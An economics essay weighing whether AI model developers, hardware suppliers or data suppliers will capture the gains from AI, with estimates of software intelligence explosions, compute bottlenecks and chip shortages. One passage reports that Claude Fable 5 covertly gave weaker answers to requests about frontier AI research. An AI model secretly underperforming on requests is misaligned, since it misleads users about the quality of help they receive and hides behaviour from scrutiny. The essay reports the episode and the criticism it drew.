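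If a shortage of experimental compute stalls the loop, most research spending would therefore also go to that compute. If software alone can produce an explosion, experimental compute should not take nearly all the money. Estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so they don't rule out either outcome.

### AI researchers need chips too

The example treats labour and compute as separate, but AI systems that do research run on chips. The pay for their work therefore covers both chip rental and a fee for the model. As a result, even at σ = 2, a model developer may receive much less than labour's 76%.

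In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines a competitive economy where AI can do every kind of work. No worker can earn more than it would cost to do the same job with compute, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Nobody charges extra for the algorithms. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes an AI model's owner, who adds a markup to the competitive cost of compute and labour. The markup takes 25% of the value added in cognitive work, a figure chosen for illustration. Without the markup, competition in the simulation eliminates any lasting surplus.

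A model developer's markup depends on the best alternative to its model. Suppose an hour on a chip produces research worth $10 with the best free model and $15 with the developer's own model. If chips are so scarce that users of the free model compete for every hour, the rent rises to $10 an hour and the developer can charge at most $5 for its model. If new factories bring the rent down to $3, the developer still can't charge more than $5, because customers would switch to the free model. Customers keep the remaining $7 of the $15.

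Now suppose the free model improves until an hour with it is worth $14. The developer can then charge only $1, whatever the chips cost. If chips are still scarce, their rent rises to $14, so the chip owner gains from the free model's progress. In this example, scarcity determines what the chip owner earns, and the lead over the free model determines what the developer earns.

### Why scarcity rent moves

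Suppose each AI chip needs one kilowatt of power, and a region has 100 chips and enough power for 120. Chips are the limit, so their owners earn the scarcity rent, and an unused kilowatt is worth very little. If 30 more chips arrive, power becomes the limit. Chip owners now compete for grid connections, and whoever controls those connections earns the rent, even though the amount of power has not changed. Teece (2018) argues that, for innovation in general, profits go to the owners of bottlenecks and the bottleneck can shift.

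A model developer's breakthrough can also shift gains to chip suppliers by raising the price the developer pays for chips. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of compute limits automation, the value of each unit of compute falls steadily as more becomes available. If AI's abilities are the limit, the value of compute can jump when a new algorithm makes it possible to automate another kind of work.

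Cheaper AI may also raise the price of things in fixed supply outside the AI supply chain, such as well-placed land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) finds that this happens only if total spending on AI falls as it gets cheaper. People then use the money they save to bid up the price of these things. If they use so much more AI that their total spending on it rises, the rent on land falls.

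High profits also lead rivals to build factories and large customers to design their own parts, as OpenAI is doing with its Jalapeño chip. Hicks identified three forms of substitution: people buy more of the products that need less of the expensive input, firms adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and inventors look for new methods. When chips are expensive, for example, developers have more reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them. This search takes time, so substitution is probably easier over ten years than over one.

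Long contracts protect a buyer against shortages, but they can also commit it to paying the rent after the shortage ends. Teece describes how Apple persuaded Canon to help develop a laser printer in the 1980s by promising to pay for a certain number of copier engines. Apple got a specialised supplier but took on much of the financial risk. AI developers have made similar promises on a far larger scale. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion in infrastructure obligations over about a decade. About 80% of these either cannot be cancelled or require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so if demand weakened or compute became cheap, those customers could leave while Anthropic still owed its suppliers.

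### Temporary and lasting rents

A lasting rent is worth much more than a temporary one. Suppose the memory maker that earns $25 of scarcity rent on each $100 stack has a production line that makes one stack a year. With future income discounted at 10% a year, the line's rent is worth $250 today if it is permanent, but only about $62 if new factories end the shortage after three years. The accounts for the first three years would be identical in both cases, so an investor could not use them to decide which price to pay.

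A rent is more likely to last if new suppliers cannot enter at a reasonable cost, or if customers would find it expensive to switch even once they had alternatives. A patent, a method that rivals cannot work out or years of customer data may protect a rent in these ways, but a long queue for chips does not, because it gives other firms a reason to build capacity.

A fixed supply doesn't guarantee that a supplier keeps the gains either. Song compares two cases in which the stock of compute is fixed and AI becomes more productive. In the first, customers want a fixed amount of AI output, and producing it takes compute and other resources. Better software makes that amount cheaper to produce, and the rent on compute, which is a constant fraction of the other costs, shrinks with them, from 64 units to almost nothing in his simulation. In the second, compute limits AI output, and customers still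 want more than the limit allows. The rent then rises from about 446 units to 607. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that chip suppliers' gains depend on whether demand for AI grows faster than software reduces the number of chips needed to meet it.

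## The view that model developers will keep the gains

If AI did all the research at one company and improved quickly without new chips, the company would pay little of the gain to chip makers. If rivals could not match the improvement, it would not have to pass the gain on to customers either. The argument that developers will keep most of the money depends on both conditions. It also depends on the trained model, rather than the hardware it runs on, being what customers cannot get elsewhere.

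### How fast software could improve on the same chips

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that the chips used to train such a model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. Once the copies can do every task in AI research, a developer will have a far larger research staff than it could hire. The first copies with this ability may be slow. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, then until efficiency improves, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand people.

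Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much fully automating AI research would speed up software progress. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They expect a much smaller increase in the pace of software progress, by a factor of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, compared with 2020–2024.

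The 8 is a compromise between the results of several rough methods. Five AI researchers were asked how much faster AI progress as a whole would become, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so they doubled this to 10 for software alone. Adding up the researchers' estimates for separate sources of speed-up gave 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Interviews for the forecast *AI 2027* led to 21, while the forecast's own analysis ranged from 5 for a superhuman coder to 417 for a superhuman researcher. Davidson and Houlden chose a figure near the low end because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

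Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is more cautious. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he doubts that ten times as many researchers would find efficiency gains ten times as fast. People may already be finding most of the practical ones, so automation might double the rate or raise it by only a fifth.

Progress then keeps accelerating if the returns to software research are above 1. The returns are the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate the returns by starting from a measurement in image recognition and adjusting it five times.

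| Adjustment | Reason | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains after pre-training | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
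| − 0.5 | Improvements get harder to find by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Only part of this chain is based on measurement. Epoch AI's range for the starting figure is 0.8 to 2.4, and that figure is for the efficiency of training image classifiers, not of running AI researchers. The 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times, but the other adjustments are mostly judgement.

Davidson and Houlden chose bounds of 0.4 and 3.6, a third of the median of 1.2 and three times it, and treat a value between 0.4 and 1.2 as just as likely as one between 1.2 and 3.6. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which gives their roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. The result is sensitive to individual steps in the estimate. For example, their factor of 2 for added capability lies between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies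 of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the median to about 1.0 and make the chance of acceleration about even, while using 2.5 would raise the chance to nearly 70%.

When σ = 1 and the shares are equal, the returns exceed 1 if λ is more than twice β, which is the condition given earlier. Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. With the same λ and the β of 0.8 from the earlier example, the returns would be below 0.4.

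New models also take months to train, which could delay the next round of improvements. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a 30-fold gain, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Adding such a trade-off to Davidson and Houlden's simulation barely changes its results.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about 20% that they would compress ten. These estimates depend on a further guess, that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. They also assume that the developer never pauses for safety checks or legal review. Davidson and Houlden write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". Their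 broader conclusion, that progress could easily be three times faster for a year but not thirty times, depends less on any one input.

### From a short lead to a lasting one

Fast progress alone does not make a developer rich, because its competitors might speed up just as much. But in a January 2025 essay quoted by 404 Media, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He was writing about countries, and he called this only a possibility. If export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might stay ahead for a long time.

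For a single company to do the same, several things have to be true:

- Its best model speeds up its own research more than rivals' models speed up theirs.
- Rivals cannot use that model for their research, or soon copy the methods behind it.
- The company can keep paying for chips while it holds something back from customers.
- The gap lasts long enough, and matters enough to customers, to earn money.

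A small lead can easily become a large one. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and software that doubles every three months, the recent pace that Davidson and Houlden assume. One is three months behind, so the leader's software is twice as good. The leader then automates its research and speeds up by their median factor of 8. In the three months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader completes eight doublings, which makes its software 256 times as good as the follower's. The follower then speeds up too, and if both hold that pace, the ratio stays at 256, although the follower is still only three months behind.

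That ratio measures research capacity, not what customers would pay. It also shrinks when progress slows. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns fall to zero as software reaches its limits, so a follower with equal chips eventually catches up. The leader can profit after that only if it used its time ahead to gain something else, such as customers who would find it costly to leave.

Anthropic put the argument to a practical test in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would quietly give weaker answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. The system card, the safety document released with the model, listed training pipelines, infrastructure for large training runs and chip design as examples. Anthropic justified the limits by citing the ability of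 recent models to "accelerate their own development", in a passage Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the limits visible, but The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the restriction itself stayed.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so that the "power imbalance increases". In the thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that a laboratory worried about runaway progress should instead keep its best model out of its own frontier research and let others use it, so that the frontier would stay where it was. Ball told his followers that the secrecy strengthened the claim that safety talk is a cover for monopoly.

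Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which suggests that a developer can withhold research help from rivals and still sell nearly everything else. But there is no sign yet that the limits have widened Anthropic's lead. OpenAI and Google use their own models for research, so the limits mainly hurt developers without comparable models. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reported that experts expected Chinese laboratories in particular to face difficulties. Making the limits visible also weakened them, because a researcher who sees a refusal can switch to another company's model.

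### The trained model as the scarce asset

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives an economic reason why developers might keep the gains. Leonard Wossnig, who built the simulation, argues that "the scarce, hard-to-reproduce asset is the trained model and the brand". Anyone can rent broadly similar chips, so competition lowers what chip owners earn. Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer, so the simulation gives the model's owner a markup.

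That markup brings the owner about 13% of the economy's output each year, which Wossnig considers the conservative case. If the owner's pricing power grows and AI takes over whole jobs instead of assisting people, the share roughly doubles. Both figures follow from the markup he assumes. He says they describe a mature market, since the leading developers were still losing money when he wrote. His simulation also includes a case in which the markup shrinks as free models catch up and more providers enter, and disappears under full competition.

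This claim is hard to reconcile with the argument about leads. If anyone can rent similar chips, so can the leader's rivals, and only the leader's knowledge keeps it ahead. If rivals cannot get enough chips, the lead is safer, but chips are scarce and their owners can charge more. Amodei's version relied on scarcity, since the durable advantage he described depended on denying China the hardware. That does not protect a company from American rivals, so to stay ahead of them it must either learn faster than its methods spread or secure more chips than its rivals can.

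### Copying, leaks and the pull to sell

Amodei was responding to such a case of copying, the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reasons through problems step by step and had come close to American models in some respects. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported his reply that several companies could make good reasoning models only "temporarily", until everyone moved to larger scale. On this account, competitors can imitate a new method cheaply at first, but keeping up becomes expensive as the scale grows.

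Later evidence somewhat weakens this reply. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports that by early 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download led the most-downloaded charts, and OpenAI had released free models of its own, partly in response. The downloads show that many users could manage without the best model, though not that the free models were as good, since downloads reflect price as well as quality. If only developers with enormous computing budgets can keep up, compute protects the leader more than the model itself does.

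Researchers also take ideas with them when they leave. Goldman's report on the Fable 5 dispute mentions that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, had joined Anthropic the month before, and it quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist and had since left. Those who expect leads to last can answer that automation will reduce such leaks. Ball expects automated research to happen almost entirely out of public view, and he describes most efficiency gains as small and medium-sized improvements to training data, software and model design that add up. A departing researcher can take one big idea to a competitor much more easily than hundreds of small adjustments, many of them found by AI agents that the developer keeps.

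Theft is a harder objection to answer, because anyone who stole the trained model would get the benefit of all those adjustments at once. Eth and Davidson want precautions in place before AI speeds up software progress too far, including security strong enough to resist state hackers.

A developer that keeps its best model to itself also gives up sales. Anthropic announced Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in April 2026 and did not release a version for general use until June. Its stated reason was the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities, not a wish to get ahead in research. A much longer delay would be costly for Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Amodei in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). It would also give rivals time to release an equally good model and take Anthropic's customers.

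A developer can avoid most of this cost by selling the model while blocking its use in competing research, but its lead still has to last long enough for customers to adopt the model. Amodei told Patel that start-ups adopt a new product many months before large enterprises do, because big companies need legal approval and have to change their systems. He still expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology. Even so, a three-month lead could end before the largest customers start paying for the model.

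### Whether suppliers can charge the leader more

A developer with a secure lead may still lose some of its gains to suppliers that can see how much it earns. In the earlier example of a scarce chip, the chip owner earned $10 an hour and the developer kept $5 for its better model. That example assumed every buyer paid the same price, but large compute contracts are negotiated individually. A supplier that the developer cannot replace could ask for part of the $5, and for more as the developer's lead grows.

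Wossnig would answer that developers can get similar chips elsewhere, so no supplier can insist on a higher price. Google's in-house chips and OpenAI's planned Jalapeño strengthen this argument for NVIDIA and the cloud companies, but less so for foundries and memory makers, which both designs still need. The developer's bargaining position therefore also depends on whether it can keep improving its software on the chips it already has, which Forethought's estimates address. If it can, it can turn down a higher price and wait. If each round of research needs more chips for experiments, it will lose its lead by waiting.

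## The view that makers of scarce hardware will keep the gains

Several writers at Epoch AI doubt that a developer could keep improving its models for long without buying more chips. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without trying it, and every trial requires chips. If AI supplied a million extra researchers tomorrow, there would still be only enough chips for the same number of experiments, and progress would soon depend on whoever could deliver more hardware.

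### Why experiments may limit research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe AI research as a process with two inputs, thinking and the data that experiments produce. If the two are complements, more thinking helps only until the data runs short, and developers then need more chips to run experiments. AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that serve it.

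Epoch AI's case depends heavily on this shortage, because its estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find allow for a software explosion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the returns to software research, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. The best data came from the open-source chess engine Stockfish and gave returns of about 0.83, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1. The median estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but each used a single data point. Erdil and Barnett accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers.

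Erdil and Barnett cite two similar growth rates as evidence that progress in AI software needs more compute. Compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, and both have grown faster in AI than in other kinds of software. Better hardware may let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. But AI was also attracting a lot of money and talent, which could have raised both rates, and Erdil and Barnett concede that the similarity cannot show how strongly one depends on the other.

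The size of the experiments may matter as well as their number. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that a research team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion. The improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, a developer cannot replace one large experiment with many small ones.

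Hardware can slow the research loop at two other points. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a shortage of inference compute could limit how much work AI researchers do, and a shortage of training compute could limit the models built on their discoveries.

### The comparison with manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of how easily researchers can replace experiments, so they looked at other industries. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett write that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

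They do not show the calculation, but Davidson reconstructs the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and that σ stays constant. With compute fixed and an unlimited supply of AI researchers, the limit is:

fastest possible progress = today's pace × 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
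|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Progress would also slow as it neared the limit, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Estimates of σ for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace. A modest error in σ can therefore change the forecast from a brief speed-up to explosive progress.

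Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research than in a factory. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model or stop a trial early if the results look poor, and a maker of washing machines has no equivalent. The manufacturing studies also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, which alone would exceed the limit of five. In the studies used to estimate σ, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands.

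Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have had time to adjust. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new ways of working were effective, and that might take experiments.

### What the growth of research compute implies

The history of AI fits the simple formula badly. Research compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, far more than research staff. If the two began with equal shares of spending, and compute then grew a thousandfold while labour grew tenfold, compute's share should have dropped to about 12% at σ = 0.7. Instead, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that provide a breakdown.

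Defenders of the bottleneck argument can reply that the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than compute in general. As those runs grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so a developer has to buy far more just to run the same number. This would explain why compute still takes so much of the budget. If the number of large experiments stayed constant while research labour grew tenfold, research effort at σ = 0.7 would rise by a factor of 2.4. Experiments would be a tighter limit than before, but extra researchers would still be useful.

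Davidson answers that the number of these experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If this number strictly limited algorithmic progress, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. He also points out that doubling an algorithm's efficiency allows twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But if Erdil is right about scale, and the benefits of the best ideas appear only in the largest models, extra experiments with less capable models will not find those ideas.

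Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1. With 1,000 times as much research labour, the formula gives a pace between 10 and 32 times today's, which he regards as a small difference. With 100,000 times as much labour, the range is 20 to 316 times, and compute could decide the outcome. On his view, a developer might keep most of the early gains, then lose bargaining power as its research came to depend on new chips.

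Compute can matter even if σ is exactly 1 and there is no upper limit. A calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns to extra researchers roughly threefold, to below 1. Direct estimates of σ using data from AI companies are inconclusive, since Whitfill and Wu got conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

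The two camps' views are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance to a different event, in which algorithmic progress runs ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade while compute at most doubles.

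### When better software means fewer chips

A shortage of experiments gives developers a reason to want chips, but it does not guarantee chip makers a high price. The main economic objection to the hardware view is that better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient, so a task needs a third of the chip time and costs a third as much. What happens to chip demand depends on η, the price elasticity of demand:

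change in chip demand = 3^η / 3 = 3^(η − 1)

If η is 1.5, customers run 5.2 times as many tasks, and chip demand rises by 73%. If η is 0.5, they run only 1.73 times as many tasks, and chip demand falls by 42%. If η is 1, the extra use cancels the saving, and chip demand stays the same.

These figures assume that chip rents stay the same. If the number of chips is fixed instead, and chips are the only cost, the rent adjusts until demand equals supply. It rises by 44% when η is 1.5 and falls by two-thirds when η is 0.5. With η at 1.5, doubling the chip supply would turn the 44% rise into a 9% fall, so owners of scarce hardware need demand to grow faster than factories can expand.

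### From the DeepSeek fall to the shortage of 2026

Investors had to judge this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DeepSeek seemed to have caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. On 27 January, NVIDIA's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The fall made sense if η was below 1 and developers would soon need fewer chips. Some investors may also have worried about Chinese competition or thought the shares too expensive.

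Demand for compute has since grown enormously. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The number of tokens processed by Google, and by the industry as a whole, has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them, for a model of fixed size, has been growing 3.4-fold.

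The gap may be narrower than those rates suggest. Improvements in memory and in the links between chips helped capacity for AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Token counts also combine small and large models. As small models improve, everyday users can switch to them, leaving the largest models to programmers and others who will pay more.

Rental prices are a more direct measure of scarcity. An older chip normally gets cheaper to rent as newer ones do more work per dollar. But in May, *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that NVIDIA's H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. In mid-October, customers of smaller cloud companies were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions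 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the "implied" price of a newer NVIDIA chip, the B200, at $9.52 an hour in late November, up 4.7% in a week. Because that price is implied, it is not comparable with either H100 figure.

Such prices should be treated with some caution because CNAS relied partly on data from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it surveys cloud companies and buyers and checks their answers against transactions, including some it arranged itself.

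So far, the fear that efficient software would leave chips idle has proved wrong. But rising demand does not show that η is above 1. Models became more capable and more companies adopted them, so use would have grown even if the price of a task had not changed. If adoption slows while software keeps getting more efficient, the investors who sold in January 2025 may still prove right.

### How profits follow the tightest input

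An AI chip is useless without memory, packaging and power, so supply grows only as fast as the slowest of them. CNAS traces how the tightest constraint has changed. In 2023 it was advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. In 2024 and 2025 it was most often power for data centres, and by 2026 it was memory and logic wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut processors.

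On the hardware view, scarcity rent should move in the same order. Packaging should have become less profitable once TSMC expanded it, even though TSMC was packaging more chips. Owners of sites with a grid connection should have done best in 2024 and 2025, and memory makers after that. The price of some types of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose more than 600% in 2025, which fits the prediction. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. When memory makers switch to HBM, phone and laptop makers have to compete for the remaining DRAM, which raises its price too.

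AI companies used to get more of a scarce part by outbidding other industries, but this is now harder for the most specialised parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging by value in 2025. They can still outbid each other, but this raises the price without increasing the total number of chips.

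A memory shortage can help or hurt NVIDIA. Suppose buyers will pay $40,000 for a finished processor, and NVIDIA spends $10,000 on its parts, including $5,000 for memory. If the memory maker raises its price to $15,000 and buyers will not pay more, NVIDIA's margin falls from $30,000 to $20,000. But if the shortage also reduces the number of finished processors, buyers may bid the price up to $50,000, and NVIDIA's margin returns to $30,000. The hardware view therefore predicts high profits for whoever sells the scarcest input, but not for every hardware firm at once.

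The supplier of the scarcest input may also charge less than it could. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it fears that AI demand could disappear. Part of the rent then goes to those established customers. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up sales of the H200 to China, NVIDIA moved its TSMC capacity to newer chips with confirmed American orders. Google had no such reserved capacity, and analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because it could not get enough packaging.

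Different firms can also face different shortages at the same time. In late 2025 Microsoft was still most concerned about energy, and a few months later OpenAI executives named chips as their main concern. A company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand and can lead to the next chip shortage.

Memory makers have seen such booms end badly. More than 20 significant producers competed in the 1990s, and repeated gluts bankrupted so many that only three main ones remain. After losing money on memory, the survivors cut investment in new factories in 2023 and 2024, which helped cause the present shortage. Chip makers are now spending heavily again. TSMC alone planned to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

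Leading developers may nevertheless become more dependent on these suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top developers could hold a much larger share within a few years. They would then have few other users left to outbid, so their compute could not grow much faster than the total output of chip factories.

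## The view that data is the limit, and what data and tool suppliers earn

A developer with plenty of chips still needs data to train its models. Some researchers argue that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data, and that the data AI needs for many jobs does not exist yet. If so, firms that can produce it should be able to charge a lot. These firms have grown fast, but the largest one with published figures pays most of its revenue to the people it hires. The firms' owners have gained mainly from rising valuations and takeovers.

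### How much progress comes from data

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after they account for extra compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that much of this remainder comes from data. He compares two free models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which have almost identical designs and training set-ups, although Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of artificial maths problems, programs and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills developers test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 retains more obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests for.

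He calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, reports a similar experiment with designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied, so the gains overlapped.

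The models in this experiment were tiny, which probably makes data look more important than it is for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, so careful filtering helps it a lot, whereas a large one can absorb poor text along with good. Newer designs also keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. Most of the data sets were selections from the same crawl of the web, which researchers can filter only so far.

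Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had earlier fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as the main argument against a data shortage, because it suggests that most algorithmic progress makes data go further. A common approximation for a model's error shows what this means:

error ≈ 1/N^α + 1/(q × D)^β

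N is the model's size, D is the amount of data, and q is how much the model learns from each unit of data. The exponents α and β set how fast the error falls. If researchers double q, the model needs half as much data for the same result, so a fixed stock of text lasts longer.

But a better learning method and better text both raise q, so their effects are hard to separate in an estimate that only counts words. The distinction matters for profits because a developer owns its learning method but may have to buy its data. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 paper, has since written for Epoch AI that "algorithmic progress" is "probably a bit of a misnomer", because the term also covers better data. Two of his co-authors, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, later founded a company that sells training environments.

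### Why AI agents may need data that nobody has collected

That company is Mechanize, whose founders explain their reasoning in *How to fully automate software engineering*. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) ask readers to imagine training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. No amount of compute would make up for the shortage of text. They think AI agents similarly lack suitable training data today, because text from the internet taught models to handle language but not to work reliably on their own.

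Erdil and colleagues expect developers to begin with recordings of professionals doing the job. Without such examples, a model would fail every task, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, would have nothing to strengthen. Once the model succeeds some of the time, the developer puts it in a training environment. Mechanize sells environments in which a model might add a feature to a program or find a bug. With more compute, the model can make more attempts and become more skilled. Erdil and colleagues also expect that models trained in enough varied environments will learn how to learn on the job, much as training on varied text gave them general language skills.

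In May 2025, training environments were crude. The standard connection to Slack, an office messaging service, did not support search, and most environments did not let several agents work together. Grading was a harder problem. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it cannot easily judge whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether it does what a customer with vague wishes wanted. Without a way to grade these qualities, a developer cannot train a model for them or tell whether it has mastered them.

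Mechanize profits if developers believe this, which is a reason to discount its forecast of a severe shortage somewhat. Millidge, who has no such stake, also describes developers paying doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and model answers, and commissioning close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon for agents to practise on. He concludes, less hopefully than Mechanize, that models which need so much hand-made material still lack a general ability to learn.

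### How use produces data and data produces better AI

People do not have to make all of this data by hand, because work that AI already does leaves records behind. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model around this data loop. Each task in their economy goes to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply, and the loop runs as follows:

1. Doing a task leaves records, such as transcripts of customer calls.
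2. Training on the records makes machines better at the task.
3. The same machines then produce more, which leaves more records.
4. Some of the records also help with similar tasks, which machines may then take over.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a small version of the loop inside NVIDIA. An in-house assistant, NVInfo AI, answers questions and records the conversations, its response times and the reasons users give for liking or disliking an answer. Engineers use the feedback to improve the parts of the system that performed badly.

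Each extra record helps less than the one before. Farboodi and colleagues write:

machine productivity at a task = f × D^η

Here D is the useful data so far, f is a constant for each task, and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, doubling productivity takes four times as much data.

In a simplified case, a fixed number of machines perform one task. They start with 100 records and at first add 100 a month, and that rate rises in proportion to their productivity. At η = 0.5, productivity doubles in two months, but the next doubling takes four months and the one after that eight. Productivity keeps rising, but its growth rate falls, as in a research loop below the threshold.

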